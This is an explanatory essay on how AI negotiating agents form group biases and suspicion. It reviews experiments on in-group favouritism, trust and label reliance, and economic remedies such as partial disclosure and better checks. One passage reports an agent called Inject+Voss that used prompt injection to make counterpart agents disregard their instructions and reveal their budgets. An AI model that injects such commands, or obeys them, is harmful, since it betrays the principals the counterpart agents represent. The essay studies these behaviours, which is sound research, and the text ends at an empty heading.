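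GPT-6 Astra seemed free of favouritism in the live games, where it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. But it favoured its own group by 5.6 points after reading a log in which each group favoured itself. This favouritism was 0.2 points when the log contained only Astra's own past choices and 5.0 points when it contained only other agents' choices. Astra had started every live game with an even split, so it had only fair behaviour to observe and copy.

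This is a self-confirming expectation with a good outcome. So a test of Astra among its own copies might reveal little about how it would behave in a market where other agents favour their own kind. Caticha and colleagues' simulations led them to a similar conclusion about testing agents one at a time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed the same pattern as Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but showed little favouritism towards its own, even when the log contained many examples of it.

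The study also added five rounds of invented hostility to the agents' real histories. In one version, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group. Some models then favoured their own group more and others favoured it less, with no general trend. In another version, two members of the agent's own group targeted the agent while the rest went along. With 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, the agent then gave much less to members who had not taken part, mostly by keeping points for itself. Having the rest of the group publicly reprimand the two offenders repaired the agent's attachment to the group better than an apology or the return of the points.

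By contrast, when one member was caught cheating, agents gave nothing to that member and treated the rest of the group almost as before. A single dishonest seller might therefore do little harm to family X's reputation, while a series of dishonest sellers, or one whom the rest of the family seems to tolerate, could do much more harm.

### Trust, advice and reputation

Small preferences can also build up over many encounters. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) ran 500-turn simulations with 20 agents, using six fairly small open-weight models. In each turn, one agent met another at random and could compliment it, cooperate with it, offer it an alliance, criticise it, gossip or stay neutral. Each agent had a trust score for every other agent, starting at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

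Agents trusted both groups about equally when the labels were hidden. When the labels were visible, they trusted their own group more than the other by an average of 0.014 to 0.100, depending on the model, and the gap was still growing at the end. The agents directed more of their friendly acts to their own group without becoming more negative overall. Total counts of friendly and hostile acts would not show this, much as the French grocery chain could miss biased managers who spoke less to minority cashiers.

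Lee's simulation had part of the feedback loop built in. Fixed rules raised trust on both sides after a compliment or cooperation, and the prompt showed each agent its current scores. The experiment therefore shows how a small preference grows under those rules, but not how an agent would keep its own records. Lee predicted that scarcity would not reduce the bias, but limiting how often agents could cooperate, if anything, reduced it.

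A second study by Lee in 2026 found that agents also favoured arbitrary groups in single decisions. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* points out that the agents gave up nothing in these decisions. The same objection applies to the basic experiment in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, where 64 agents in two groups divided points between other participants. Each agent chose one of 13 divisions, in which more for one recipient meant less for the other. The agents favoured their own group under three exchange rates between the recipients' points. This favouritism disappeared when the researchers described the other group as human.

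Labels can also affect how much an agent believes what others tell it. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. Without labels, models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. This rose to 16.7% when the peers were labelled as members of the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another. Models discounted peers labelled with an arbitrary colour or a different model family, but it was unclear whether they discounted peers labelled human.

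In this experiment, ignoring the other group helped, because its members were always wrong. But in another version, one peer from the other group gave the correct answer while the model's own group was wrong. Models then adopted their group's wrong answer 21.4% of the time, more often than when nobody disagreed with the group. A buyer's agent that reacted this way might become less accurate when a seller from family X honestly corrected it.

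Reputations can form even when nobody has a group label. In *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, Guo and Xu (2026) simulated workplaces where identical agents had only numbers for names. The agents did randomly assigned jobs, and every attempt had the same 80% chance of success. Within a single run, the agents still came to see certain individuals as suited to certain jobs. No such pattern appeared across runs, which suggests that these opinions grew out of chance events and conversation.

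An AI boss that assigned jobs based on past events made the opinions stronger. An early success could lead to more work of the same kind, and so to more evidence that the agent was good at it. Guo and Xu's index of how closely agents tied roles to types of people averaged about 0.9 with a boss and 0.7 without one. However, these were mainly opinions about individuals, and the chance of success never changed, so no agent became worse at a job because of a low opinion. A language model that read the logs found stereotypes in 98 to 100% of runs, with or without a boss, so this measure is of little use for comparing conditions.

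### Do the prompts create the effect?

A sceptic could argue that these experiments create the behaviour they measure. When an agent has to choose between two groups named in a short prompt, it has little information besides the group labels. The prompt may also resemble a well-known psychology experiment in the model's training data, and the model may reproduce the expected result.

Some of the evidence supports this objection. When GPT-4.1 mini could not keep any points itself, it gave all ten to one side in more than half of its decisions. Deleting the phrase "you receive nothing either way" reduced this to a quarter, and letting the agent keep points reduced it to zero. Rewriting the version in which the agent could keep points in plain prose also removed GPT-4.1 mini's history effect. But nine stronger models still showed a history effect of more than 2 points under all four wordings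 tested.

The invented histories don't fit well with the idea that models are acting out a textbook experiment. A model repeating the classic finding would favour its own group, not switch sides after seeing its group favour the other. In the voting games, Del Giudice and colleagues changed only the labels, so the labels must have caused the factions. The result also held when they removed Gemma from the groups and gave all the models the same sampling settings, which control how random a model's output is.

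These checks show that the label has an effect in these prompts, but not how large the effect would be in a real negotiation. Deployed agents also read prompts, so an effect that depends on the prompt can still do harm. But a negotiator's prompt would also contain price limits, product details and the principal's instructions, and one line about the counterpart's model family might have little effect alongside them.

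Asking models to reason before they answer may help, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, it cut the rate at which models adopted the mistake to 6.7% without labels, 8.1% with their own group's label and 5.6% with another group's label. Most of the differences between groups were no longer statistically clear. But the agents in the voting games still split into factions, even though they often wrote thousands of characters of reasoning before each vote.

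### What is missing from the loop

Most of these experiments show that a label changes an agent's conduct, which covers the first two links of the loop together. Few measured what the agents expected from the other group. An agent may favour its own group without expecting bad faith from others, so better information about them might not change its behaviour.

The later links have some support. The trust scores in Lee's simulation and the AI boss's job history show how a record can enlarge small differences, and the favouritism towards newcomers shows an agent applying its experience to strangers. But in both simulations the researchers decided what went into the record, so neither shows whether an agent would leave out its own hostile offer when recording a hostile reply.

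The evidence is weakest for the third link, where a counterpart becomes hostile because of how an agent treated it. Agents in several of the experiments could react to one another, but both sides usually saw the labels. If a GPT agent is cold to a Qwen agent that was cold to it first, the GPT agent may be responding to the coldness or to the word "Qwen". Snyder and Swann avoided this problem in their noise contest by giving the questionnaire to only one side. A similar test with AI agents would show the label to the buyer's agent, hide all labels from the seller's agent, and compare the seller's replies.

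The agents in these games voted, shared points, exchanged compliments or answered questions, but they did not bargain over prices, and none had a private value or cost. An agent that received two points out of ten could not refuse them, so an unfair division never caused a deal to fail, whereas an offer of £650 can in the espresso example. In price bargaining, a seller from the buyer's own model family still gains from a higher price, so a buying agent that favours it may be giving away its principal's money.

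## Bargaining trials with AI agents

The employer in Phelps's model gives a group's average exactly as much weight as the evidence supports. An AI negotiator that did the same would ignore the label "model family X" if it predicted nothing, and rely on it more as it became more informative. In a task where researchers could calculate the right weight, language models neither ignored uninformative labels nor relied more on labels that were more informative.

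### How much weight a label gets

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, tested models on patients instead of sellers. Each prompt described two simulated patients by a set of numbers, and the model chose which should have priority. Some numbers always helped predict a patient's risk. The others, called proxies, tended to differ between two hidden groups, and the researchers controlled whether they also predicted risk. In the main tests, the prompt included 80 other patients with their risk scores, so the model could work out which numbers predicted risk.

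To measure reliance on the proxies, the researchers changed one patient's proxy values to those the patient would have had in the other group, and kept everything else the same:

reliance = P(model picks the patient with group 1's values) − P(model picks the patient with group 0's values)

They averaged this over 99 pairs of patients, showing each pair in both orders. For comparison, they fitted a standard statistical model, a Bayesian linear regression, to the same 80 examples and measured its reliance in the same way.

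When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's average reliance was zero. With 12 numbers per patient, the language models' reliance was about 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers then made the proxies more predictive in steps, until they accounted for about a third of the variation in risk, and the regression's reliance rose to 23 points. For each point that the regression's reliance rose, the language models' rose by only 0.05 points on average across Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen, and by only 0.28 in a repeated measurement of GPT-5.6 Terra.

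An audit that only checks whether a label changes decisions would miss whether a model relies on it by the right amount. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when it should have been zero and 21 points when it should have been 23, so it looked equally biased in both cases, although it was about right in the second. Accuracy didn't show this either, because models could rank patients about equally well while relying on the proxies to very different degrees.

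If buying agents make the same errors, a meaningless label alone could start the loop of suspicion, and good conduct by family X might do little to stop it. But new evidence of bad conduct might also add little to the suspicion, which would keep the loop weak.

How a label is displayed also matters. Wu and Xiao divided each proxy into four bands, which still predicted nothing, and showed the bands either as "level 1" to "level 4" or as arbitrary two-letter codes.

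| Model | Reliance on ordered levels | Reliance on arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 |

The difference was statistically clear for every model except DeepSeek. A negotiator might therefore give too much weight to labels with an obvious order, such as star ratings or customer tiers, and less to unordered labels such as model family names.

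A name can still have a large effect if it has strong associations. In a task based on real hospital records, replacing a patient's insurer and admission source with values typical of the other group changed Sonnet's choices by only 0.2 points on average. But in one version, changing the insurer from Blue Cross to Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes, justified a change of about 10 points, and Sonnet's choices changed by 40. The name of a well-known model family with a bad reputation might have a similar effect.

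### Whether to believe what the other side reports

Unlike ranking patients, negotiating involves communication, so a negotiator has to decide how far to believe its counterpart. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) studied this decision with a game about two urns, one with mostly red chips and one with mostly blue. The model had to judge which urn a chip came from. A simulated participant drew another chip from the same urn and reported its colour. The report was true 80% of the time, but the prompt omitted this, so the model had to state how reliable it thought the participant was.

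Suppose the two urns are equally likely and 70% of the chips in the red urn are red, while 70% of those in the blue urn are blue. A report of a red chip from an 80% reliable source should raise the probability of the red urn from 50% to 62% (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). If the model treats the source as only 50% reliable, the probability stays at 50%.

The researchers ran 6,600 sessions with ten model configurations, changing only the description of the participant. Some models often gave exactly 50% and almost never a figure just above it, which suggests they were declining to judge the participant. The gap between Black and white participants was widest for GPT-5.6 Luna at high reasoning effort.

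| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | Participant described as Black | Participant described as white |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions where it declined to judge | 46% | 9% |
| Average reliability when it did judge | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Average reliability over all sessions | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Luna rated Black participants slightly higher in the sessions where it judged them, so anyone who audited only those sessions would conclude that it favoured them. The pattern varied between models. Claude Opus 5 never declined to judge anyone, and GPT-5.6 Terra declined slightly more often for white participants. Adding an irrelevant description such as "left-handed" also made models decline more often.

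This could harm a seller as much as suspicion would. If the café's agent gives no weight to anything family X's sellers report, a good-faith seller gains nothing by producing the service history.

Instructions made the problem worse. When the prompt warned Luna, at low reasoning effort, that reports "are not always accurate", it declined to judge 72% of Black participants, up from 34%, and 37% of white participants, up from 13%. When told to treat the description as irrelevant, it declined in 63% to 93% of sessions for every group, including participants with no description.

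Evidence about the individual worked much better. In a longer version, the same participant reported for twelve rounds. After each round, the researchers revealed whether the report had been true and scored the model's stated reliability against that. By the last rounds, the gap between Black and white participants was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations tested. Luna's stated reliability for both rose from 0.51 to 0.76, roughly in line with Laplace's rule of succession:

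reliability = (true reports + 1) ÷ (all reports + 2)

For example, after nine true reports out of eleven, this gives 10 ÷ 13, or 77%. Scoring without revealing the truth did not help Luna, which then declined to judge nearly everyone.

This is encouraging evidence that an individual record can replace a label over repeated encounters. But the simulated participants told the truth equally often no matter how the model treated them, so suspicion could not change their conduct. The model also received feedback on the truth in every round, even after ignoring a report, which a guarded buyer would not get.

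### What agents do with their beliefs

Even an accurate belief about a counterpart may have little effect on the bargaining. Cosentino and colleagues had AI agents negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery time, colour and warranty. Each agent had randomly chosen priorities, and in some conditions one or both agents also received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. The table shows the results of 100 negotiations per condition between agents running on the model Qwen3-235B. A score of 0 means the deal is no better for the agent than walking away, and 1 means it is the agent's ideal deal.

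| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's average score | Seller's average score | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer benefited. With this many talks, chance could explain both the seller's lower score and the extra failures, but the buyer's gain is too large to be due to chance.

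The agents understood the information. Their written reasoning showed that informed buyers identified the seller's priorities with more than 70% accuracy by the middle of the talks. But sellers tended to use what they knew to please the buyer, while buyers used it to decide what to hold back. Neither side reliably got something it valued in return for a concession. Requiring agents to name a concession and a request before each offer did not make deals more efficient, and the share of informed talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%.

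If final prices generally follow the first price proposed, as they did in these talks, a label may mainly affect the opening offer. Once the café's agent has opened at £650 instead of £800, what it learns about the seller may come too late to undo the effect on the final price.

This also means that a hostile opening might simply work. In the espresso example, a guarded buyer gained £280 from each deal with a good-faith seller. If a share *f* of its talks fails, it earns an average of

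£280 × (1 − *f*)

This is more than an open buyer's £200 when *f* is below 29%. The example assumed that half the talks would fail. Being guarded was already the better choice with a bad-faith seller, so below 29% the agent would do best to be guarded with everybody, and the label would stop affecting its posture. In the car negotiations, between 12% and 22% of talks failed in the four conditions above, but the researchers did not tell those agents to open with hostile offers, which might make talks fail more often.

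The link between first and final prices is also only a correlation, because the agents chose their own opening prices, and an agent that opened high may have held out longer too. An agent that makes poor use of a list of priorities might still act on a suspicion of bad faith, since withholding information takes less skill than arranging a good trade.

### Warmth, dominance and failed talks

Whether hostility helps a negotiator depends partly on how often it ends the talks. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent faced every other, producing about 120,000 negotiations. One scenario was the sale of a chair, where only the price was at stake. In the other two, between a landlord and a tenant and between a recruiter and a job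 candidate, both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues.

A language model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). The researchers then estimated how each trait was related to the results:

result = *a* + *b* × warmth + *c* × dominance + error

Warm agents reached deals significantly more often in all the scenarios, but got less from the deals they made. In the scenarios with several issues, they still earned more overall because fewer of their negotiations ended without a deal. Dominant agents got more from the deals they made, but created less joint value. Dominance had no significant effect on how often agents reached a deal.

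These results suggest that coldness may lose a negotiator more deals than firmness does. The café's agent might open at £650 in a friendly tone without losing many sellers, while a curt refusal to answer questions could drive them away. However, the researchers did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways.

The agent that claimed the most value, Inject+Voss, got its counterparts to reveal their bargaining positions through prompt injection, which means placing commands in a message to make the other agent disregard its own instructions. It then answered any worse proposal by asking "how am I supposed to do that?", a technique from the negotiation writer Chris Voss. Because Inject+Voss acted in bad faith, its counterparts had good reason to keep their budgets secret, which would have been guarded rather than hostile.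 They rated it among the worst 4% of agents, so its bad record would have been deserved.

The agent with the best combined results also protected its information, but treated its counterparts well. It was instructed to analyse its own goals, the price range and the other side's likely priorities before bargaining, and to keep that analysis private. It reached a deal in 81% of its talks, claimed more value than 93% of agents, and left a better impression than about 97%. So an agent that is unsure about family X can keep its information private without being hostile.

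All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the competition could not show how agents treat different model families. Each negotiation was also a single encounter. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest studying repeated negotiations between agents with memory, in which the effects of warmth might build up or change.

### Markets with real goods

In a market, agents can also choose whom to deal with. For Project Deal, Anthropic ran four copies of a marketplace at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented instead by Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model.

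People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

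A label that revealed the model would therefore be informative. An agent that knew it was dealing with Haiku could reasonably open with a tougher offer. This would be Phelps-type discrimination, and it would add to the losses of people who had the weaker model.

But those people might not react. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. If neither the agent nor its principal notices a bad deal, neither has a reason to retaliate, and the inequality can last without escalating hostility.

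Some participants asked their agents to bargain aggressively, and one told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of such instructions. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more.

This doesn't show that aggression is harmless or useless. The reported p-value for buyers implies a margin of error of roughly $4 either way, so the trial could have missed an effect as large as the advantage of having Opus. Participants also chose their own instructions and traded with colleagues in a market that Anthropic had not tried to make competitive.

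Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled follow-up. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. An agent chatted with each employee for about five minutes, then tried to exchange the book for one the employee would enjoy. To test how well the agents understood the employees, Anthropic had each employee rank ten books and compared the ranking with the agent's. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from random guessing.

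The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their principals. An agent unsure what its principal wants may hesitate, change its mind or refuse a good offer, and the other side could easily record this as bad faith.

Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. If this is true of bargaining generally, a model family's conduct depends more on its developer than on its many users, which would make a bad reputation easier to escape.

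### The missing experiment

None of these trials gives a bargainer a label for the other side and then follows both sides through repeated price negotiations. Arnold and colleagues varied a label and repeated the encounter, but the participants did not bargain or respond to how they were treated. The competition and the two markets involved real bargaining, but did not vary what an agent knew about its counterpart's group.

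An experiment could do all of this with the espresso machine. Buying agents would get new private values and selling agents new private costs for each negotiation. All the sellers would run on the same model with the same instructions. The researchers would randomly assign each seller to family X or family Y and show the family only to the buyer's agent. Any difference in behaviour between the families would then have to come from how buyers treated them.

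The table shows how the researchers could test each link of the loop separately.

| Link | What the researchers change | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Label to expectation | The family shown to the buyer | The buyer's estimate of the chance of bad faith, before its first offer |
| Expectation to posture | The reputation given to the family, such as 20% or 60% bad faith | The opening price and how much the buyer discloses |
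| Posture to response | The opening message, replaced at random with an open or a guarded one | How often the seller stalls, hides the service history or walks away |
| Response to record | Whether the log keeps the buyer's opening offer | How the buyer describes the seller in its notes |
| Record to next encounter | Whether the next seller is the same one, another from that family, or one from the other family | The change in the buyer's estimate and opening price |

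A suspicious buyer's opening message may combine a low price, a cold tone and little information. If the agent writes its own message, the researchers can't tell which of these the seller reacted to. By replacing some opening messages, they could vary the three separately and also test whether coldness does more damage than a low price.

All five links could exist and still produce only a small effect. Over one trip round the loop, the strength of the feedback is the product of three responses:

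*k* = (rise in guardedness per point of suspicion) × (rise in stalling per point of guardedness) × (rise in suspicion per point of stalling)

Suppose these are 0.5, 0.35 and 0.8, so that *k* is 0.14. If the families' reputations alone create a 40-point gap in suspicion, the feedback adds 5.6 points in the first round, 0.8 in the second, and less in each later round. The gap settles at 40 ÷ (1 − 0.14), or about 47 points. The suspicion would be partly self-confirming, but most of it would come from the original reputation. If *k* were 1 or more, the gap would keep growing until it reached some limit, such as buyers being guarded with every seller from family X.

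The trials so far suggest different values for the third response. If agents adjusted their suspicion as little as the models Wu and Xiao tested adjusted their reliance, this response would be around 0.05, and the loop would hardly strengthen itself. If agents learned from the log as Luna learned from verified reports, the response would eventually be close to 1. The first response may also vary, because an agent near the 40% threshold in the espresso example could switch from open to guarded after a single bad encounter.

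Testing the first three links would not require an unusually large experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in stalling from 45% to 55%, the researchers would need about 400 talks with an open message and 400 with a guarded one. Studying repeated encounters would take more talks, because talks that share a record influence one another. A hundred talks in one market might count as little more than a single observation, so the researchers would need to run many separate markets.

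After perhaps twenty rounds, experimenters could hide the labels in half of the markets. If family X's sellers immediately behaved like family Y's, their hostility would have been a reaction to the buyers. If they stayed hostile, they would have to be carrying something over from earlier talks, such as notes advising them not to trust buyers.

The design would also need to let sellers prepare. A deployed model doesn't normally retrain itself between talks, so hostile replies alone would be evidence of retaliation, not of the process in Coate and Loury's model. To test that process, the researchers could let each seller's principal pay for an inspection or rewrite the agent's instructions between rounds, after seeing how buyers had treated other sellers from its family. They could then count how many principals in family X stopped paying for inspections because honest preparation no longer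 got them a better offer.

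## Remedies in theory: choosing what each side is told

Besides hiding a label, a platform could change what a negotiator knows by revealing part of the truth, checking counterparts more carefully, letting counterparts prove things about themselves, or keeping its records differently. Economists study such choices as information design, which means choosing who learns what, and how precisely, to change how people or agents behave.

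### A rule for messages

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the standard model. A designer commits in advance to a rule for which message to send in each situation. The receiver knows the rule, sees the message, updates its belief with Bayes' rule and then does whatever suits it best.

The example in Kamenica and Gentzkow's "Bayesian Persuasion" is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no investigation she acquits everybody, and with a perfect one she convicts 30%. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. It then points to guilt in 60% of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore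 convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The judge's beliefs must average back to the prior, the belief she started with:

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%

A platform can raise well-informed buyers' opinion of some sellers from family X only by lowering their opinion of others. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit on the beliefs a designer can produce. Shifting opinions in this way can still change a great deal, because a buyer's posture switches at a cutoff, and a lower opinion does no further harm to a seller whom the buyer already distrusts.

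The limit applies only if the receiver starts with the right average. If buyers believe that 60% of family X bargains in bad faith but the true figure is 20%, publishing it can improve their opinion of the whole family.

### Hiding the label

In the earlier pricing example, where an item costs the seller 40 and buyers value it at 100 or 60, the seller asks 100 only if more than one-third of buyers value it at 100. Suppose the market has two equally large groups of buyers, and the platform can show or hide the group label. The table gives averages per buyer across both groups.

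| High-value shares | Label | Prices | Seller's gain | Buyers' gain | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.2 | Visible | 100 and 60 | 22 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | Hidden | 60 for all | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | Visible | 100 and 60 | 28 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | Hidden | 100 for all | 24 | 0 | 12 |

If the two groups' shares are 0.4 and 0.2, hiding the label leaves the seller with a pooled share of 0.3, so it asks everyone for 60. Every deal happens, and only the seller is worse off. If the shares are 0.6 and 0.2, the pooled share is 0.4, and the seller asks everyone for 100. The second group loses its low price, the first group gains nothing because it was already being asked for 100, and the seller also earns less.

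The platform therefore has to know the mix of buyers before it hides anything, and that mix can change. In the first market, hiding the label would backfire if the group with a share of 0.4 grew to more than two-thirds of buyers.

The seller might also work out the hidden label from a proxy, such as the wording of an agent's messages or the options it requests by default. Suppose the shares are 0.4 and 0.2, and a proxy identifies either group correctly with probability *x*. Among buyers who appear to belong to the first group, the share with a high value is

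0.4*x* + 0.2(1 − *x*) = 0.2 + 0.2*x*

This exceeds one-third only if *x* is above two-thirds, so a weak proxy does no harm. But if the proxy is right 75% of the time, the seller asks 100 of everyone who appears to be in the first group. The average loss of surplus is then 6.5, slightly more than when the label was visible. A quarter of the second group also faces a price of 100 because the proxy misclassifies them. Hiding a model family's name while leaving its habits easy to recognise could therefore be worse than showing the name.

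### Revealing part of the truth

A platform can do better than hiding the label if it knows more about buyers than the label reveals. Take only the group with a high-value share of 0.4, and suppose the platform knows what each buyer would pay. It picks a quarter of the high-value buyers at random, who make up 10% of the group, and identifies them to the seller. Of the remaining 90%, exactly one-third have the high value, so the seller is willing to ask them for 60.

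| What the seller learns | Seller's gain | Buyers' gain | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group's average | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| Every buyer's value | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| The identity of a quarter of the high-value buyers | 24 | 12 | 0 |

Every deal now happens, the seller earns as much as before, and buyers get all the recovered surplus. At exactly one-third the seller is indifferent between the two prices, so a cautious platform would identify a few more buyers. If it identified 30% of those with the high value, the seller would gain 24.8 and the buyers 11.2.

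These three outcomes are the corners of a triangle. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) proves that for every point in such a triangle, there is some way of informing the seller that produces it. No point outside the triangle is possible, because the seller must earn at least what it would at its best single price, buyers' gain can't be negative, and the two gains can't add up to more than the available surplus.

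Partial disclosure is also an option in the market where hiding the label backfired. The platform could leave the labels visible and, in the group where the share of high-value buyers is 0.6, identify two-thirds of those high-value buyers to the seller. The seller would still earn 36 per buyer from that group, the buyers' gain would rise from zero to 8, and no deal would fail.

Whether the policy hurts anyone depends on what it is compared with. The identified buyers are no worse off than if the seller had known only the group's average, because they would have paid 100 then too. In a 2013 version of the paper, Bergemann and colleagues show that a designer can always divide a market so that buyers gain as much as possible in total and no type of buyer does worse on average than under the single price. But the identified buyers pay 40 more than other buyers with the same value, by chance.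 They would have been better off in the mixed market where a hidden label led to a price of 60 for everyone. The seller would prefer to know every buyer's value.

The platform must also learn buyers' values, but Bergemann and colleagues note that buyers would have a reason to misreport them even to an intermediary that wanted to help. In the example, a high-value buyer who passed as a low-value one would avoid any risk of being identified.

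### Better checks

In the analysis of partial disclosure, buyers' values are treated as fixed, but a seller can choose whether to prepare for good-faith bargaining. Better information can therefore change whether sellers prepare, as well as the offers they receive.

In the earlier good-faith example, a buyer is open only if it thinks the chance of good faith is at least 60%. The background check comes back clean for 80% of good-faith sellers and 40% of bad-faith ones. In family X's bad equilibrium, only 20% of sellers prepare. A clean check raises the chance of good faith only to one-third, so buyers stay guarded and preparing gains a seller nothing.

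Suppose a better check comes back clean for only 10% of bad-faith sellers. After a clean result, the chance that a seller from family X is in good faith is now

0.2 × 0.8 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 ÷ 0.24, or 67%

Buyers therefore become open after a clean check, and preparing is worth 10 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 7 to a seller. If 85% of sellers can prepare at a cost of 7 or less, 85% will. The bad equilibrium disappears because buyers have reason to trust a clean check even while only 20% of the family prepares, so their opinion of family X doesn't have to improve first.

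The new outcome sustains itself. With 85% of sellers in good faith, a seller whose check isn't clean still has a 56% chance of being in good faith, so buyers stay guarded with those sellers and the incentive to prepare remains. A buyer gains about £39 per seller compared with being guarded throughout, whereas the gain under the old check was £23 even with family Y. Family Y's unprepared sellers lose, because buyers are now open with only one in ten of them, down from four in ten.

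A smaller improvement might achieve nothing. The bad equilibrium persists until the share of bad-faith sellers with a clean check falls to about 13%, so cutting that share from 40% to 15% would leave family X in it. Giving every good-faith seller a clean check wouldn't help either if 40% of bad-faith sellers still got one, because a clean check would raise the chance of good faith only to 38%.

Making sellers easier to check can also introduce discrimination when they compete for a single contract, as in the model by Echenique and Li. They suggest that this fits the mixed results of organisations' training programmes for reducing bias. A platform would therefore need to know whether its buyers judge each seller separately or pick one winner.

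### Proof that counterparts offer themselves

A platform may not need to investigate sellers if they can prove their good faith. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and Sanford Grossman, in a paper the same year, explained why voluntary proof can spread through a whole market.

Suppose four equally common kinds of seller have reliability scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30. Each seller can prove its score at no cost, and buyers assume that a silent seller has the average score of all silent sellers. If nobody offers proof, that average is 60, so sellers with scores of 90 and 70 gain by proving them. The average among the silent then falls to 40, so sellers with a score of 50 prove theirs too. Only sellers with a score of 30 stay silent, and buyers can infer their score from their silence. Economists call this unravelling.

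In the good-faith example, if sellers could prove their good faith freely and reliably, preparing would be worth the full 10 to a seller. Buyers would be open with every seller that proved its good faith, whatever its family, and guarded with the rest. Family X's bad equilibrium would disappear, as it did with the better check.

Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, review several reasons why unravelling can stop early. Proof may cost money. Buyers may also not know whether a seller has any evidence to show. For example, buyers couldn't tell the espresso sellers who had lost their service histories from sellers with something to hide. Finally, buyers may fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. This may be a risk with LLM agents, which might not treat a missing document as a signal.

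Proof can also harm whoever offers it, since a café that proves it would pay £1,000 for the machine can expect to be charged £1,000. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2023) shows that avoiding this depends on how finely a buyer can control what it reveals. In the paper's main example, rescaled here, the most each buyer would pay is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the item costs its only seller nothing. The seller's best single price is 50, which earns it an average of 25 per buyer and leaves buyers an average gain of 12.5.

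If a buyer can reveal only everything or nothing, no buyer does better than this, and all of them may do worse. The seller might assume that a silent buyer has a value of 100 and charge that price. Buyers then gain nothing by staying silent, and nothing by disclosing either, because the seller charges them the full value they reveal.

Partial proof can help both sides. Suppose a buyer can use something like a student card to show that its value is below 50 without showing the exact figure. The seller charges cardholders 25 and everyone else 50. Average gains rise to 31 for the seller and nearly 16 for buyers. Further discounts for buyers who can prove values below 25, 12.5 and so on raise the averages to about 33 and 17. These groups don't unravel, because buyers gain nothing by proving their exact values. Even a buyer with a value of exactly 50 pays 50 whether the seller knows that figure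 or only that the value is between 50 and 100.

Even all-or-nothing proof can help a buyer when sellers compete. In another of the paper's examples, two shops each charge 2 if they know nothing about a buyer's taste. A buyer who strongly prefers one shop can reveal this to the other shop alone, which then cuts its price to its cost of zero to try to win the sale. The preferred shop then has to cut its own price to 1. An AI negotiator that can contact many shops could use this tactic with little effort.

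*From Design to Disclosure* proves a more general result. Under conditions that fit price bargaining, including values that vary continuously, voluntary partial disclosure can come arbitrarily close to any outcome a designer could achieve. A market might therefore reach a good outcome without a designer, but it might also reach a bad one, depending on what everyone expects. The result doesn't extend to the two-value example, where a quarter of the high-value buyers had to pay 100. Those buyers have identical values and would all choose whichever message got them a price of 60, so none would volunteer to pay 100.

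### Ratings that allow for the opening offer

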